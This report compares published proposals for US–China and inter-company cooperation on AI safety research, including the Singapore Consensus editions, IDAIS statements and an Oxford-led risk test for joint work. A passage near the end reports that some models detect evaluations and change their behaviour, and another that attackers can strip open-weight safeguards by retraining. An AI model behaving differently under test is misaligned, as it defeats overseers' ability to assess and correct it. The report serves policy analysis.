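# AI safety research areas proposed for cooperation among competitors: the published lists compared

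## What the lists are and who writes them

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for things that companies and governments may want to share even with competitors. Its first example is the risk threshold, a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which an AI developer or a government has to act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release. One candidate is the ability to give a malicious user substantial help with a cyberattack.

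Since 2023, scientists, policy institutes, Chinese universities and AI companies have published many documents that name areas of AI safety research where competitors could cooperate. The competitors are chiefly the United States and China, but also the companies competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

One argument for sharing a threshold is that AI-assisted attacks cross borders, so a developer that stops at a sensible point is not much safer if its rival has no stopping point. Casper and Mindermann add that a few notorious incidents in one place can turn people against a technology everywhere. Sharing a threshold also seems to have little downside, since it specifies when to stop, not how to build. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but work together on safety information and standards.

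A competitor could have equally concrete reasons to refuse. Developers often express a threshold as a result on an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for something harmful, such as help with a biological weapon. Sharing the threshold in usable form therefore reveals something about the test. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that a quantitative test for a dangerous capability gives anyone who wants that capability a way to measure progress towards it. The test may also come with elicitation methods, which draw out the most a model can do so that the result does not understate it. One such method, telling a model to "think step by step", raised performance on many tasks, and developers now build it into the standing instructions of some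 reasoning models. A rival who learns a method like this for testing can also use it to improve its models' performance on other tasks.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that if a developer accidentally reveals that it has begun testing its own model for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may infer, rightly or wrongly, that the model is close to having it. Sharing a threshold in plain words therefore carries almost no risk but settles little, and a security official would not want to share a version precise enough to act on.

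### The authors

Two series of scientists' meetings have produced the best-known texts. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 to bring together senior researchers from China and the West. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares these dialogues to the Cold War scientists' conference that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. IDAIS held its fourth meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 and its fifth in London in April 2026. The full statement from the London meeting is in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Tsinghua AIR, the Tsinghua University institute that Zhang founded. Singapore runs the other series, which brought together more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff in April 2025 and again in May 2026. *Singapore Consensus*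 (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) is the write-up of the first of these conferences.

At think tanks and university institutes, a few authors can argue a position, including on what to hold back, without getting a hundred people to agree. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published Guest and Williams's brief and an earlier guide to running such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). For *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues at Oxford read more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find common ground. The Brookings Institution in Washington has run a dialogue on AI in national security with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and reports on it in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

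Chinese institutions host and co-write several of these texts and have also published their own. Wang's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* sets out what researchers at Tsinghua thought the two governments could usefully discuss.

AI companies take part by signing commitments and by contributing staff. At the 2024 Seoul summit, a group of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks. That same year, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry, released safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers had signed. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore text include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

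| Date | Document | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford statement | Chinese and Western scientists |
| October 2023 | *International AI safety dialogues* | Guest and colleagues, US think tank |
| Early 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing statement | Chinese and Western scientists |
| Early 2024 | *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* | Brookings, US think tank |
| By May 2024 | *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* | Wang, Tsinghua University |
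| May 2024 | *Topics for track IIs* | Guest and Williams, US think tank |
| 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | AI companies, at the Seoul summit |
| 2024 | IDAIS-Venice statement | Chinese and Western scientists |
| January 2025 | *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues* | Siddiqui and colleagues, Oxford |
| April 2025 | *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* | Bucknall and colleagues, Oxford and others |
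| May 2025 | *Singapore Consensus*, first edition | Tegmark and colleagues, after the Singapore conference |
| July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai statement | Chinese and Western scientists |
| April 2026 | IDAIS-London statement | Scientists and governance experts |
| July 2026 | *Singapore Consensus*, second edition | Casper and Mindermann, after the Singapore conference |

### Track II, and how its results are meant to reach governments

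Many of these documents either come out of a Track II dialogue or propose an agenda for one. Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between private citizens of different countries, here mostly scientists, scholars and former officials. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some officials attend in a private capacity. Track I talks are between governments. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, of 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West.

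Guest and colleagues describe how such a meeting should run. Participants speak for themselves, even if they know people in government well, and nobody reports who said what. The organisers try to steer the discussion away from negotiation and towards questions the participants can work out together. Afterwards, they may publish a short account of what the group agreed.

That published account is one way to reach governments. It shows each side that the other side's experts are worried too, which weakens the argument that precautions are pointless because the rival will not take any. The participants are another way, since they go home and press their own institutions to act. Guest and colleagues also hope that the trust built between participants will be a "stepping stone" to official cooperation.

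The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue comes closest to a worked example. The two teams had met nine times by February 2024. They worked discreetly, partly to give the two governments the confidence to deal with each other directly, and they agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on much the same thing in November 2024. This order of events fits the theory, but it does not show that the experts brought about the agreement, since both governments would have wanted human control of their nuclear weapons without the experts' advice.

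Founders Pledge's *Theories of change for track II diplomacy* recommends funding the organisation that houses IDAIS, but calls public discussion of Track II's value "often extremely fuzzy" because it talks of "building trust" without explaining the mechanism. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants have to theirs, as Soviet scientists did at the Pugwash Conferences during the Cold War. These ties presumably make it easier to reach the Chinese government, but they may also limit what Chinese participants can say.

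### Some terms that cause trouble

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Research in either area can also make a system more powerful, whether for its owner or for a rival who reads the published work. This is capability spillover, which Bucknall and colleagues call a "capability externality". The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. It makes a model easier to control and, for the same reason, more useful. Guest and Williams give a less obvious example, in which interpretability work done for safety seems to have helped researchers increase the amount of text a model can handle at once.

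An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its parameters (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are public. The developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards, so a release in one country can create risks in every other. Casper and Mindermann report estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

"Verification" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. System verification, the engineering sense, means showing that a system meets its own specification. The glossaries of both Singapore editions define the word this way ("did I build the system right?"). Agreement verification, the arms control sense, means checking that another party keeps a promise, ideally without seeing its secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other fly over their territory, but only with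 certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI equivalent might check how much computing power a data centre used to train a model.

Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" both for proving a property of software and for checking a rival's promise, and they acknowledge this. The Singapore texts cite them when naming "certain verification mechanisms" among the areas where rivals could cooperate, but the glossary gives only the engineering sense. The difference matters in practice because a company can prove a property of its own software alone, whereas a check on a rival's promise is of little use unless the rival also trusts the instrument.

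### Four depths of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues separate coordination, in which parties acknowledge a shared view or pursue the same goal in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. Their example of coordination is a statement on AI safety by ministers from 27 nations and the European Union at Seoul in 2024. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. The distinction is sound but a little coarse, since coordination stretches from a shared worry to a shared rulebook. It helps to tell four depths apart:

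- Talking about a risk. Each side says what worries it and commits to nothing. Brookings and Tsinghua did this when they set their governments' definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" side by side.
- Exchanging information. One side gives the other something it did not have. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon.
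- Agreeing common standards. Both sides adopt the same definition, threshold or procedure, and each applies it at home. A shared definition of an "AI incident" would be a modest case.
- Doing joint research. People from both sides work on the same problem, perhaps with the same tools or on the same computers. American and Soviet scientists did so when they developed methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests.

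Deeper cooperation is not always more dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues judge common protocols fairly safe because such protocols mostly contain what every party already knows. Joint work on the theory of evaluation could well expose less than one frank conversation about how a laboratory elicits cyber capabilities.

Two documents can name the same area but propose different depths of cooperation. The Singapore text covers cyber thresholds under a general suggestion that companies and governments may find it worthwhile to share thresholds or cooperate on them, which could mean no more than exchanging information. The London statement in Tsinghua AIR proposes a common standard with the force of law. It asks governments and developers to set cyber thresholds jointly, use them to trigger testing and delayed release, and fix them "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

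The positions reverse on the tests themselves. Casper and Mindermann count certain risk evaluations among the areas where rivals could cooperate, while the London statement calls for each leading jurisdiction to develop its own capacity to test for cyberattack capabilities. The statement also doesn't make clear whether "jointly" commits Washington and Beijing to act together or only commits each government to act with its own developers. A table with a tick for "cyber thresholds" in both columns would leave out these details.

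### What a list can and cannot show

A list is good evidence that its contributors were willing to agree publicly on its items at the time. Such agreement between Chinese and American scientists has some value in the present climate, but it does not bind their employers. Both Singapore editions state that contributors speak in their individual capacities, so including someone from OpenAI or Huawei does not commit either company.

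It is even weaker evidence about governments. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, more than 1,500 written submissions came in before an international dialogue session in 2026. Most participating groups ranked safety first, but only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI.

How these texts are written also affects what they contain. The Singapore drafts went through several rounds of comment to reach "points of broad consensus", a process that tends to drop or blur whatever one side cannot accept. Readers have no record of what was left out. Siddiqui and colleagues openly applied a similar filter, setting aside topics too sensitive for the two countries to discuss. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the method. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary avoided this by printing the two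 governments' definitions side by side instead of looking for the "lowest common denominator", which arguably makes it more informative.

Casper and Mindermann say that they do not flag every area of mutual interest, so an area's absence from their list does not mean they think sharing it would be unsafe.

Some people worked on more than one of these documents. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore text. Sören Mindermann helped write both Singapore editions, and he and Bengio also helped write the Bucknall paper, from which those editions take their idea of mutual interest. Saad Siddiqui, of the Safe AI Forum, which co-hosts IDAIS, co-wrote both Oxford papers and contributed to both Singapore editions. When two of these texts agree, it may be partly because some of the same people wrote them.

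## A test for what rivals can research together

An academic who wants to work with a colleague in a rival country already has rules to follow. National guidance typically asks her to consider whether anyone could misuse the results and whether her partner's institution has military links. She may also have to check names against sanctions lists and, in the United States, look up her subject in the Commerce Control List of export-controlled items. Very little of this guidance deals with the technology itself, so it won't help her much to decide whether a joint project on AI incident reports is safer than one on tests for cyberattack skills. Bucknall and colleagues wrote their paper to fill that gap.

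Both Singapore editions take their idea of mutual interest from the paper, but the paper covers only half of it. Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of rivals doing safety research together and leave the benefits to future work, so an area can do well on their test even if cooperating on it would achieve little. They do not claim to have settled which areas suit cooperation best.

Rivals do cooperate on strategic technology when it suits them. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, which neither could stop alone. The United States and Russia shared the cost of the International Space Station. Sharing costs does not always work well, however. ITER, a fusion project that also brings rival powers together, is nine years behind schedule. In AI, American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than those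 from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author.

### Four ways for joint work to go wrong

The most obvious worry is capability spillover. A safety result may improve a model directly, and it may also make a system reliable enough for new uses. A government that wants to keep such gains to itself will not want to produce them with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues add that spillover could be a reason not to do some research at all, even alone. That makes spillover a weaker argument against cooperation in particular, since two countries working separately might well make the same discovery a little later.

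A country that leads in AI, or believes it leads, also has to worry that its rival will gain more from joint research. The rival might apply the results directly, or pick up know-how and resources the leader shares for the project. The clearest case is elicitation methods, the techniques for getting the most out of a model. If the leader has spent years learning them and the follower hasn't, the follower learns a good deal from a joint testing exercise and the leader learns very little.

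Some projects also require secret information. Bucknall and colleagues imagine rivals estimating the damage that AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure. A good estimate depends on detailed knowledge of how that infrastructure works, which would also be useful to a hostile state planning an attack.

All of this can happen even if everyone involved behaves honestly. The remaining risk is that a participant acts dishonestly, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software the partners are building together, or by using computers lent for safety experiments to build something harmful.

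### How four research areas come out

Bucknall and colleagues assess these risks in four areas, which they chose because cooperation had already begun there or prominent groups had called for it. "Protocols" are written procedures and best practices, and "infrastructure" means the computers, software and organisations outside an AI system that help people do safety research. "Verification" includes agreement verification and system verification.

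| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

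The paper rates verification and protocols as less challenging for rivals to research together than evaluations and infrastructure. It does not advise rivals to avoid the harder two, and nothing in its table is rated worse than moderate.

### Why verification and protocols do best

The case for verification is that checking a claim can reveal less than answering an open question. A researcher who starts with only a model and works out what data it learned from could discover a great deal. If the developer has already named the dataset, a successful check shows her only that the developer told the truth. Rivals can agree in advance to check only claims of this kind, much as the Open Skies countries agreed on which sensors their aircraft could carry.

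Bucknall and colleagues see a few ways this could fail. Model checking, a mathematical technique for proving that software has a certain property, can reveal properties that the software's developers did not know about. A device that monitors an AI chip may require detailed knowledge of how the chip works. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips will also see how the owner guards the building. And a state that helps design a checking method could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. For this last problem, they propose developing the method in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

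Bucknall and colleagues also think developing checking methods jointly has advantages over working separately. A government is more likely to rely on a method that its own scientists helped to build, and the finished tool is more likely to work with each side's equipment. They want the cooperation to begin at the lowest level possible, because an agreement between rivals probably requires each side to be able to check everything the result depends on, from the hardware up.

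Under the heading of verification they include some quite different projects:

- Formal verification is system verification by mathematical proof. Existing methods cannot cope with language models or complex autonomous agents.
- Verifiable audits produce results that outsiders can confirm as accurate, which would also help a country that wants others to believe what it reports about its own models.
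- Compute verification means checking how much specialised hardware someone used. The methods are at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering, or have a backup such as spot checks on shipments of chips.
- Content verification identifies AI-generated media through hidden watermarks or through signed records of where a file came from.

A watermark standard and a monitoring device inside a rival's data centre pose very different security problems, so a single rating for both is a rough guide at best.

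Protocols get the lowest rating on every risk because they mostly record shared knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on what a developer's safety framework should contain, including how to set a risk threshold and what to do when a model crosses it. Rivals could also agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about one. They could review the existing science together, as 30 countries, including the United States and China, did for the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in 2024.

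Another candidate is a standard for protecting a model's weights (its parameters) from theft. Countries have agreed on international requirements for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own implementations secret, and Bucknall and colleagues think the same could work here if the partners share only high-level rules. The "minimal" rating looks too low, though, because even discussing what the standard must guard against could reveal where a partner's defences are weak.

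Bucknall and colleagues do expect political trouble from protocols, because states and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests. World Trade Organization rules require members to prefer international standards to domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this lets Chinese actors justify imposing standards on foreign firms in China that those actors had largely pushed through the International Telecommunication Union. The researchers consider such cases exceptional and still rate the opportunity for harm as minimal, because drafting a standard gives nobody direct access to an AI system. A company that has to redesign its product to a rival's specification might rate the harm higher.

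### Evaluations and shared infrastructure

Testing what a model can do does not by itself improve the model, but it may do so indirectly. Developers tend to try to raise their scores on a difficult benchmark once it exists, and methods for eliciting a model's capabilities carry over into ordinary use. Tests for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber capabilities also contain specialist knowledge that a government would not want to share. Joint testing is also risky because a partner may need special access to the model or to the systems that run the test.

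Plenty of evaluation work avoids these problems, though. Rivals could test for false or biased content without revealing anything sensitive. They could also check whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data, which inflates its score. Testing in many languages practically requires an international team. Researchers have built early versions of secure environments that keep sensitive test data private during the test.

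Infrastructure does worst because it has so many uses. A computer cluster large enough for serious safety experiments may also be large enough to develop something dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues argue in its favour that partners sharing a cluster have a better chance of noticing what a rival is doing than if the rival used its own machines. They regard testing software as much less risky than computing power. An international network of government AI safety institutes ran a pilot exercise using two such tools, Inspect, from the British institute, and Moonshot, from a Singaporean foundation. These tools help countries interpret each other's results without revealing how a particular test draws out a dangerous ability. Bucknall and colleagues consider it similarly safe for rivals to compare the tools that monitor AI systems for misuse.

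Bucknall and colleagues do not rate the two halves of their ranking in quite the same way. For verification and protocols, they take into account that partners can avoid the sensitive parts. They note that partners can do this with evaluations too, but their table still gives evaluations a "moderate" for sensitive information because of the biological, nuclear and cyber tests. With the same allowance, evaluations might have ranked about level with verification. The ranking therefore partly reflects how easy it is to pick a harmless project within each area.

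### Confirming the size of a training run

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute want to design a way to verify how much computation was used to train a model, and their governments are considering a rule that each must notify the other of any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Bucknall and colleagues discuss most parts of this example.

The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the developer achieves, times the number of seconds. If 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second run at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit. The institutes need a method that lets the developer prove it stayed below the limit.

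**Does the work advance capabilities everywhere?** Bucknall and colleagues use almost exactly this case as an example of research that probably does not advance capabilities. Counting operations does not improve a model. The institutes should still keep the record simple, because a detailed log of when each chip is idle would help engineers train models faster.

**Does it help one side more?** The developer knows what share of top speed it achieves, and that figure reflects engineering skill. A rival that learned the figure would know how far behind it was, and a log showing how the developer achieved that speed would help the rival catch up. So the method should report only whether the run stayed below the limit. US export controls also restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips. If the institutes build their method around such a chip, the Chinese side may learn about hardware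 it cannot legally buy. The institutes could instead use older chips that both countries have.

**What secrets does it expose?** A monitoring device built into a chip might require knowledge of the chip's design. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals for devices that would work regardless of the type of chip, which would avoid some of this exposure. Separating the design of the method from its use also helps, because the institutes can do the design work on a test bench without sending inspectors to a working data centre. Visits, and the risks they carry, come later if the governments adopt the rule.

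**Could somebody sabotage it?** One institute might introduce a flaw that makes the device miss some operations. Open development and rewards for finding flaws would help, but a state that planned to cheat would value an undiscovered flaw far more than any reward. The institutes would also want an independent check, such as spot checks on chip shipments, so that anyone hiding a large run would have to defeat both.

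On this reading, the design work can go ahead as long as the institutes hold back chip designs, detailed training logs and anything about the security of real sites. The test doesn't address whether the work is worthwhile, and the method is of limited use until governments agree on a limit to check. The engineering is also unfinished. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann's research priorities still included hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing proprietary information.

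The answer changes if the governments also want proof that the developer left material on dangerous pathogens out of the training data. This is verification too, and Bucknall and colleagues mention methods for confirming which dataset a model learned from. But somebody would have to examine the data, which is a commercial secret. The partners would also have to agree on a list of what counts as dangerous, and that list could be useful to anyone planning to make a weapon.

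### Limits of the test, and later work

The ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues call their table preliminary, do not define the levels, and do not measure how often past joint projects leaked anything. They also don't claim that their list of risks is complete. It omits honest error, where two countries build a faulty method in good faith and both rely on it. The risks are supposed to be those that either rival might see, but none of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. A Chinese security official might rate an inspection device designed largely by American engineers as more than a "minimal to moderate" risk.

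An even larger gap is that Bucknall and colleagues do not rate alignment research as an area, although they use reinforcement learning from human feedback to explain the problem of capability spillover. Alignment and interpretability are central to technical AI safety, and capability spillover is probably worst there. Readers who want to know whether rivals should share work on making models follow instructions have to apply the test themselves.

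Other researchers have chosen topics differently. In a study published a few months earlier, Siddiqui and colleagues compared documents to find where American and Chinese positions overlap. ChinaTalk reports a poll in which veterans of official US–China talks and of Track II dialogues scored twelve topics from 1 to 5, once for the chance that government talks would make progress and once for the value of that progress in reducing serious risks. The poll and the Bucknall test are best read together, because the test leaves out that value and the poll did not ask for a score on what a topic might give away.

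Bucknall and colleagues also based their verdicts on the technology of early 2025, and the problem has since become harder for evaluations. Casper and Mindermann report that some leading models can now detect tests and change their behaviour in response. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, concluded that its evaluations of Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Casper and Mindermann therefore want evaluation reports to describe the whole set-up, including how the testers elicited the model's abilities. A rival would need those details to trust a result, but Bucknall and colleagues were most reluctant to see elicitation methods shared.

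Even so, the 2026 Singapore text cites the paper in support of cooperation on risk evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues never ruled evaluations out, but the text omits their warning that evaluations are harder. It also misprints the paper's date as 2005. Agreement verification has meanwhile become a subject of its own. The text's bibliography lists two long treatments from 2025: *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues (Harack also worked on the Bucknall paper), and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation.

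The "Blomquist et al., 2025" that Casper and Mindermann cite beside the paper is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Kayla Blomquist, Elisabeth Siegel and colleagues, not the Noema article with a similar title. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from benefiting. Each country would like the research to exist but would prefer that somebody else paid for it, which is a well-known problem with public goods that none of the four risks covers.

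## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to work through a draft list of AI safety research priorities. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight scientists, including Song and Xue, wrote the draft and sent it to the participants, who commented in writing and in person. The text also appears under the names of Tegmark and Mindermann, two of the five people who coordinated the writing. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments. It also used more than a dozen existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute. Many of the priorities were therefore already in print, which helps explain how a one-day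 meeting could lead to such a long text.

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries, and the report came out in July. It too is called either Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), after its steering committee, or Casper and Mindermann, after two of its three lead writers. The committee grew from eight members to fourteen. Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI joined, raising the number of members from Chinese organisations from two to five. The third lead writer, Oskar Galeev, also works at Concordia AI, whereas the coordinators of the first edition all came from North American or Singaporean institutions. Chinese organisations therefore probably contributed more to the drafting, which makes the areas added in 2026 somewhat better evidence of what they would accept.

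Both editions cover only technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do, or adapt to, many kinds of task. They exclude policy research, so neither lists research on how to write a treaty, although both list hardware that could help check compliance with one. Bengio and colleagues admit that the contributors disagree about how to rank the priorities, but don't say who disagreed or about which priorities.

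### Two lists in one document

Each edition contains a long list and a short one, and readers can easily mistake the long list for the short one. The long list is the body of the text, with 25 numbered subsections in 2025 and 21 in 2026. It covers the problems that the contributors want somebody to work on, and a company could work on any of them alone and keep the results to itself.

The short list consists of the few passages where the writers call something an "area of mutual interest". Song and colleagues use the phrase for four kinds of work. Bengio and colleagues use it for six in their main report, and they call a seventh, dangerous-capability evaluation, an area of "shared global interest". So although Chinese and American scientists agreed in Singapore that interpretability research matters, they did not agree to share it.

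The second edition makes this mistake easier. In its summary, Casper and Mindermann say that research on managing AI's risks is "often" an area of mutual interest, at least outside "areas of sensitive intellectual property". In a note for policymakers, they add that sharing much of what researchers learn benefits everyone and does little or no harm to anyone's competitive position. The main report also calls risk assessment as a whole an area of mutual interest "in many cases". A reader who stopped after ten pages could conclude that nearly everything is on the short list. The individual flags are more informative because each covers one kind of work and most come with a reason.

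| Area | Flag in 2025 | Flag in 2026 (main report) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Yes, as a "potential" area | Yes, as a "potential" area | Sharing may be in each party's own interest |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | For some of it, with a caution | In different words, with no caution | 2025: others can act on a warning |
| Incident records and reporting | Yes, as a "potential" area | Yes | Everyone can learn from serious failures |
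| Assessing risk-management frameworks | Yes | No | Parties can compare what works and what fails |
| Filters for harmful training data | No | Yes | Easy to share, and no developer wants the material |
| Managing risks from open-weight models | No | Yes | The models cross borders and no single developer can control them |
| Monitoring tools built into hardware | No | Yes | Parties can check commitments without exposing secrets |
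| Protocols for AI agents | No | Yes | They work only if the whole industry adopts them |

### Thresholds, incidents and frameworks

Both editions list risk thresholds first, but neither gives a reason specific to thresholds. They say only that parties may find it in their own interest to share them, even with competitors. The 2025 edition (Song and colleagues) calls thresholds "useful markers for further intervention", while the 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues) is slightly firmer, describing them as "early warnings or red lines". In another subsection, the 2026 edition mentions that some companies have recently revised their safety frameworks after crossing earlier thresholds. Companies could do the same with a shared threshold unless someone else were monitoring them.

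Song and colleagues want competitors to share records of serious failures and to build the logging systems that produce them. When an AI system acts for long periods without supervision, those logs may be the only trace of what went wrong. They say sharing the records would help the whole field learn from each failure and give the public more reason to trust the technology. The 2026 flag drops the word "potential" and focuses on shared infrastructure for reporting. Bengio and colleagues also say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. This slightly weakens the argument that the field would learn from shared records, since many of them would describe failures that developers already knew how to avoid. The records would still show which developers had failed to avoid them, which would help regulators but make companies less willing to report.

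The fourth flag of 2025 concerns the frameworks in which developers set out how they manage risk. Song and colleagues want researchers to study whether these frameworks work in practice and whether a single human error could defeat them. They consider this an area of mutual interest because competitors could compare good practices and failures, but they note that outsiders know too little about how developers manage risk to assess it properly. The main report of 2026 has no such flag, but its contributors still seem interested in the subject. In the introduction, they name "risk-management standards" among the areas for cooperation, and in a subsection on organisations' safety practices, they note that audits of these practices are uncommon.

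### Dangerous capabilities and a missing caution

Song and colleagues flag only some of the research on dangerous capabilities. In their example, a company or country may discover that a new system could help criminals around the world, and may want to warn others so that they can deal with the risk. It could share that finding without sharing the test. Song and colleagues add that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share".

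The main report of 2026 contains no such caution. In the matching paragraph, Bengio and colleagues list better ways to elicit specific harmful capabilities as a research need, then say that improving these evaluations is an area of shared global interest and may be critical within several months. Taken literally, that statement covers elicitation methods too.

The 2026 edition merges the subsections on auditing and on dangerous capabilities, and drops both the caution about sharing such methods and the example that went with it. This looks more like shortening than a decision that the methods were safe to share, though the text doesn't confirm this.

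The summary's exclusion of sensitive intellectual property partly overlaps with the 2025 caution, because a company may treat its elicitation techniques as trade secrets. But the exclusion protects the owner of a secret, while the caution was specifically about methods for bringing out more dangerous behaviour. A technique for extracting knowledge about weapons from a model is dangerous in the wrong hands even if nobody owns it. The caution also matters more now because a good elicitation method can bring out more than before. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models could help someone misuse biology.

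### What the second edition added

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, much of it from the web. A filter removes harmful material from this text before training. Bengio and colleagues point to shared filters for child sexual abuse material, instructions for biological weapons and similar content. They argue that such filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from training on this material.

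The evidence on filtering pretraining data had changed since the first edition. Song and colleagues reported that harmful data in pretraining sometimes made the finished system safer and sometimes less safe, so there was little basis for asking everyone to remove it. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. This made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous abilities later as safeguards added after pretraining would have.

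The claim that no developer benefits is strong for abuse material but weaker for biology. Bengio and colleagues note elsewhere that some laboratory protocols are used in both harmless and harmful experiments. A broad filter would therefore keep some legitimate knowledge out of a model, and developers would have to agree on what to exclude. Working together would still help them, because a filter has to handle text in many languages, and an American laboratory is probably not the best judge of Chinese web pages.

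Open-weight models are flagged because they spread across borders, where no single developer can control them or monitor how people use them. Song and colleagues had already listed ways to protect these models from tampering, but did not flag them. Progress since then has been modest. In 2025 attackers could often undo the best protections with a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data. Bengio and colleagues say the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge now withstand several hundred steps. They also want developers to test what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm, which few do now.

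Bengio and colleagues credit open-weight models with distributing power and helping safety research, and warn that keeping some models closed could concentrate power. They do not ask anyone to stop releasing open-weight models. They flag a danger from these models that everyone faces, but do not say who should bear the burden of reducing it. A company that never releases its weights can support strict tests for open models without having to meet them itself.

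#### Hardware that reports on itself

None of the four items flagged in the 2025 edition concerned verification, although the introduction named it as an area for cooperation. The second edition fills this gap with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are tools built into computing equipment that could reliably report who ran what, where and how much. Bengio and colleagues flag them because, if engineers can make them work, parties could check agreements across borders without exposing sensitive intellectual property.

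Song and colleagues had described a second use, in which the hardware blocks a job that fails an authentication check, but the 2026 entry on these mechanisms covers only the reporting. This narrower version is surely easier to accept, because a government might tolerate a chip that sends a rival's inspectors a short report but would be far more suspicious of one that could block jobs. Even reporting depends on what Bengio and colleagues call "trusted hardware", and rival states would first have to agree on whose hardware to trust.

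#### Protocols for agents, and the companion report

An AI agent plans and acts with little supervision, for example by browsing the web or passing tasks to other agents. Agents from different companies need common protocols to identify themselves, exchange messages and make payments. Bengio and colleagues flag standardising these protocols because they achieve little until the whole industry adopts them. Companies would want common protocols even if agents were harmless, so this is probably the easiest of the new areas to pursue and the weakest test of whether rivals can cooperate on safety. Alibaba has already worked with the American companies Cisco and Okta to write a framework for authorising agents' actions. Adoption is still uneven, and some popular agents ignore even the long-established files that set out what automated visitors to a website may do.

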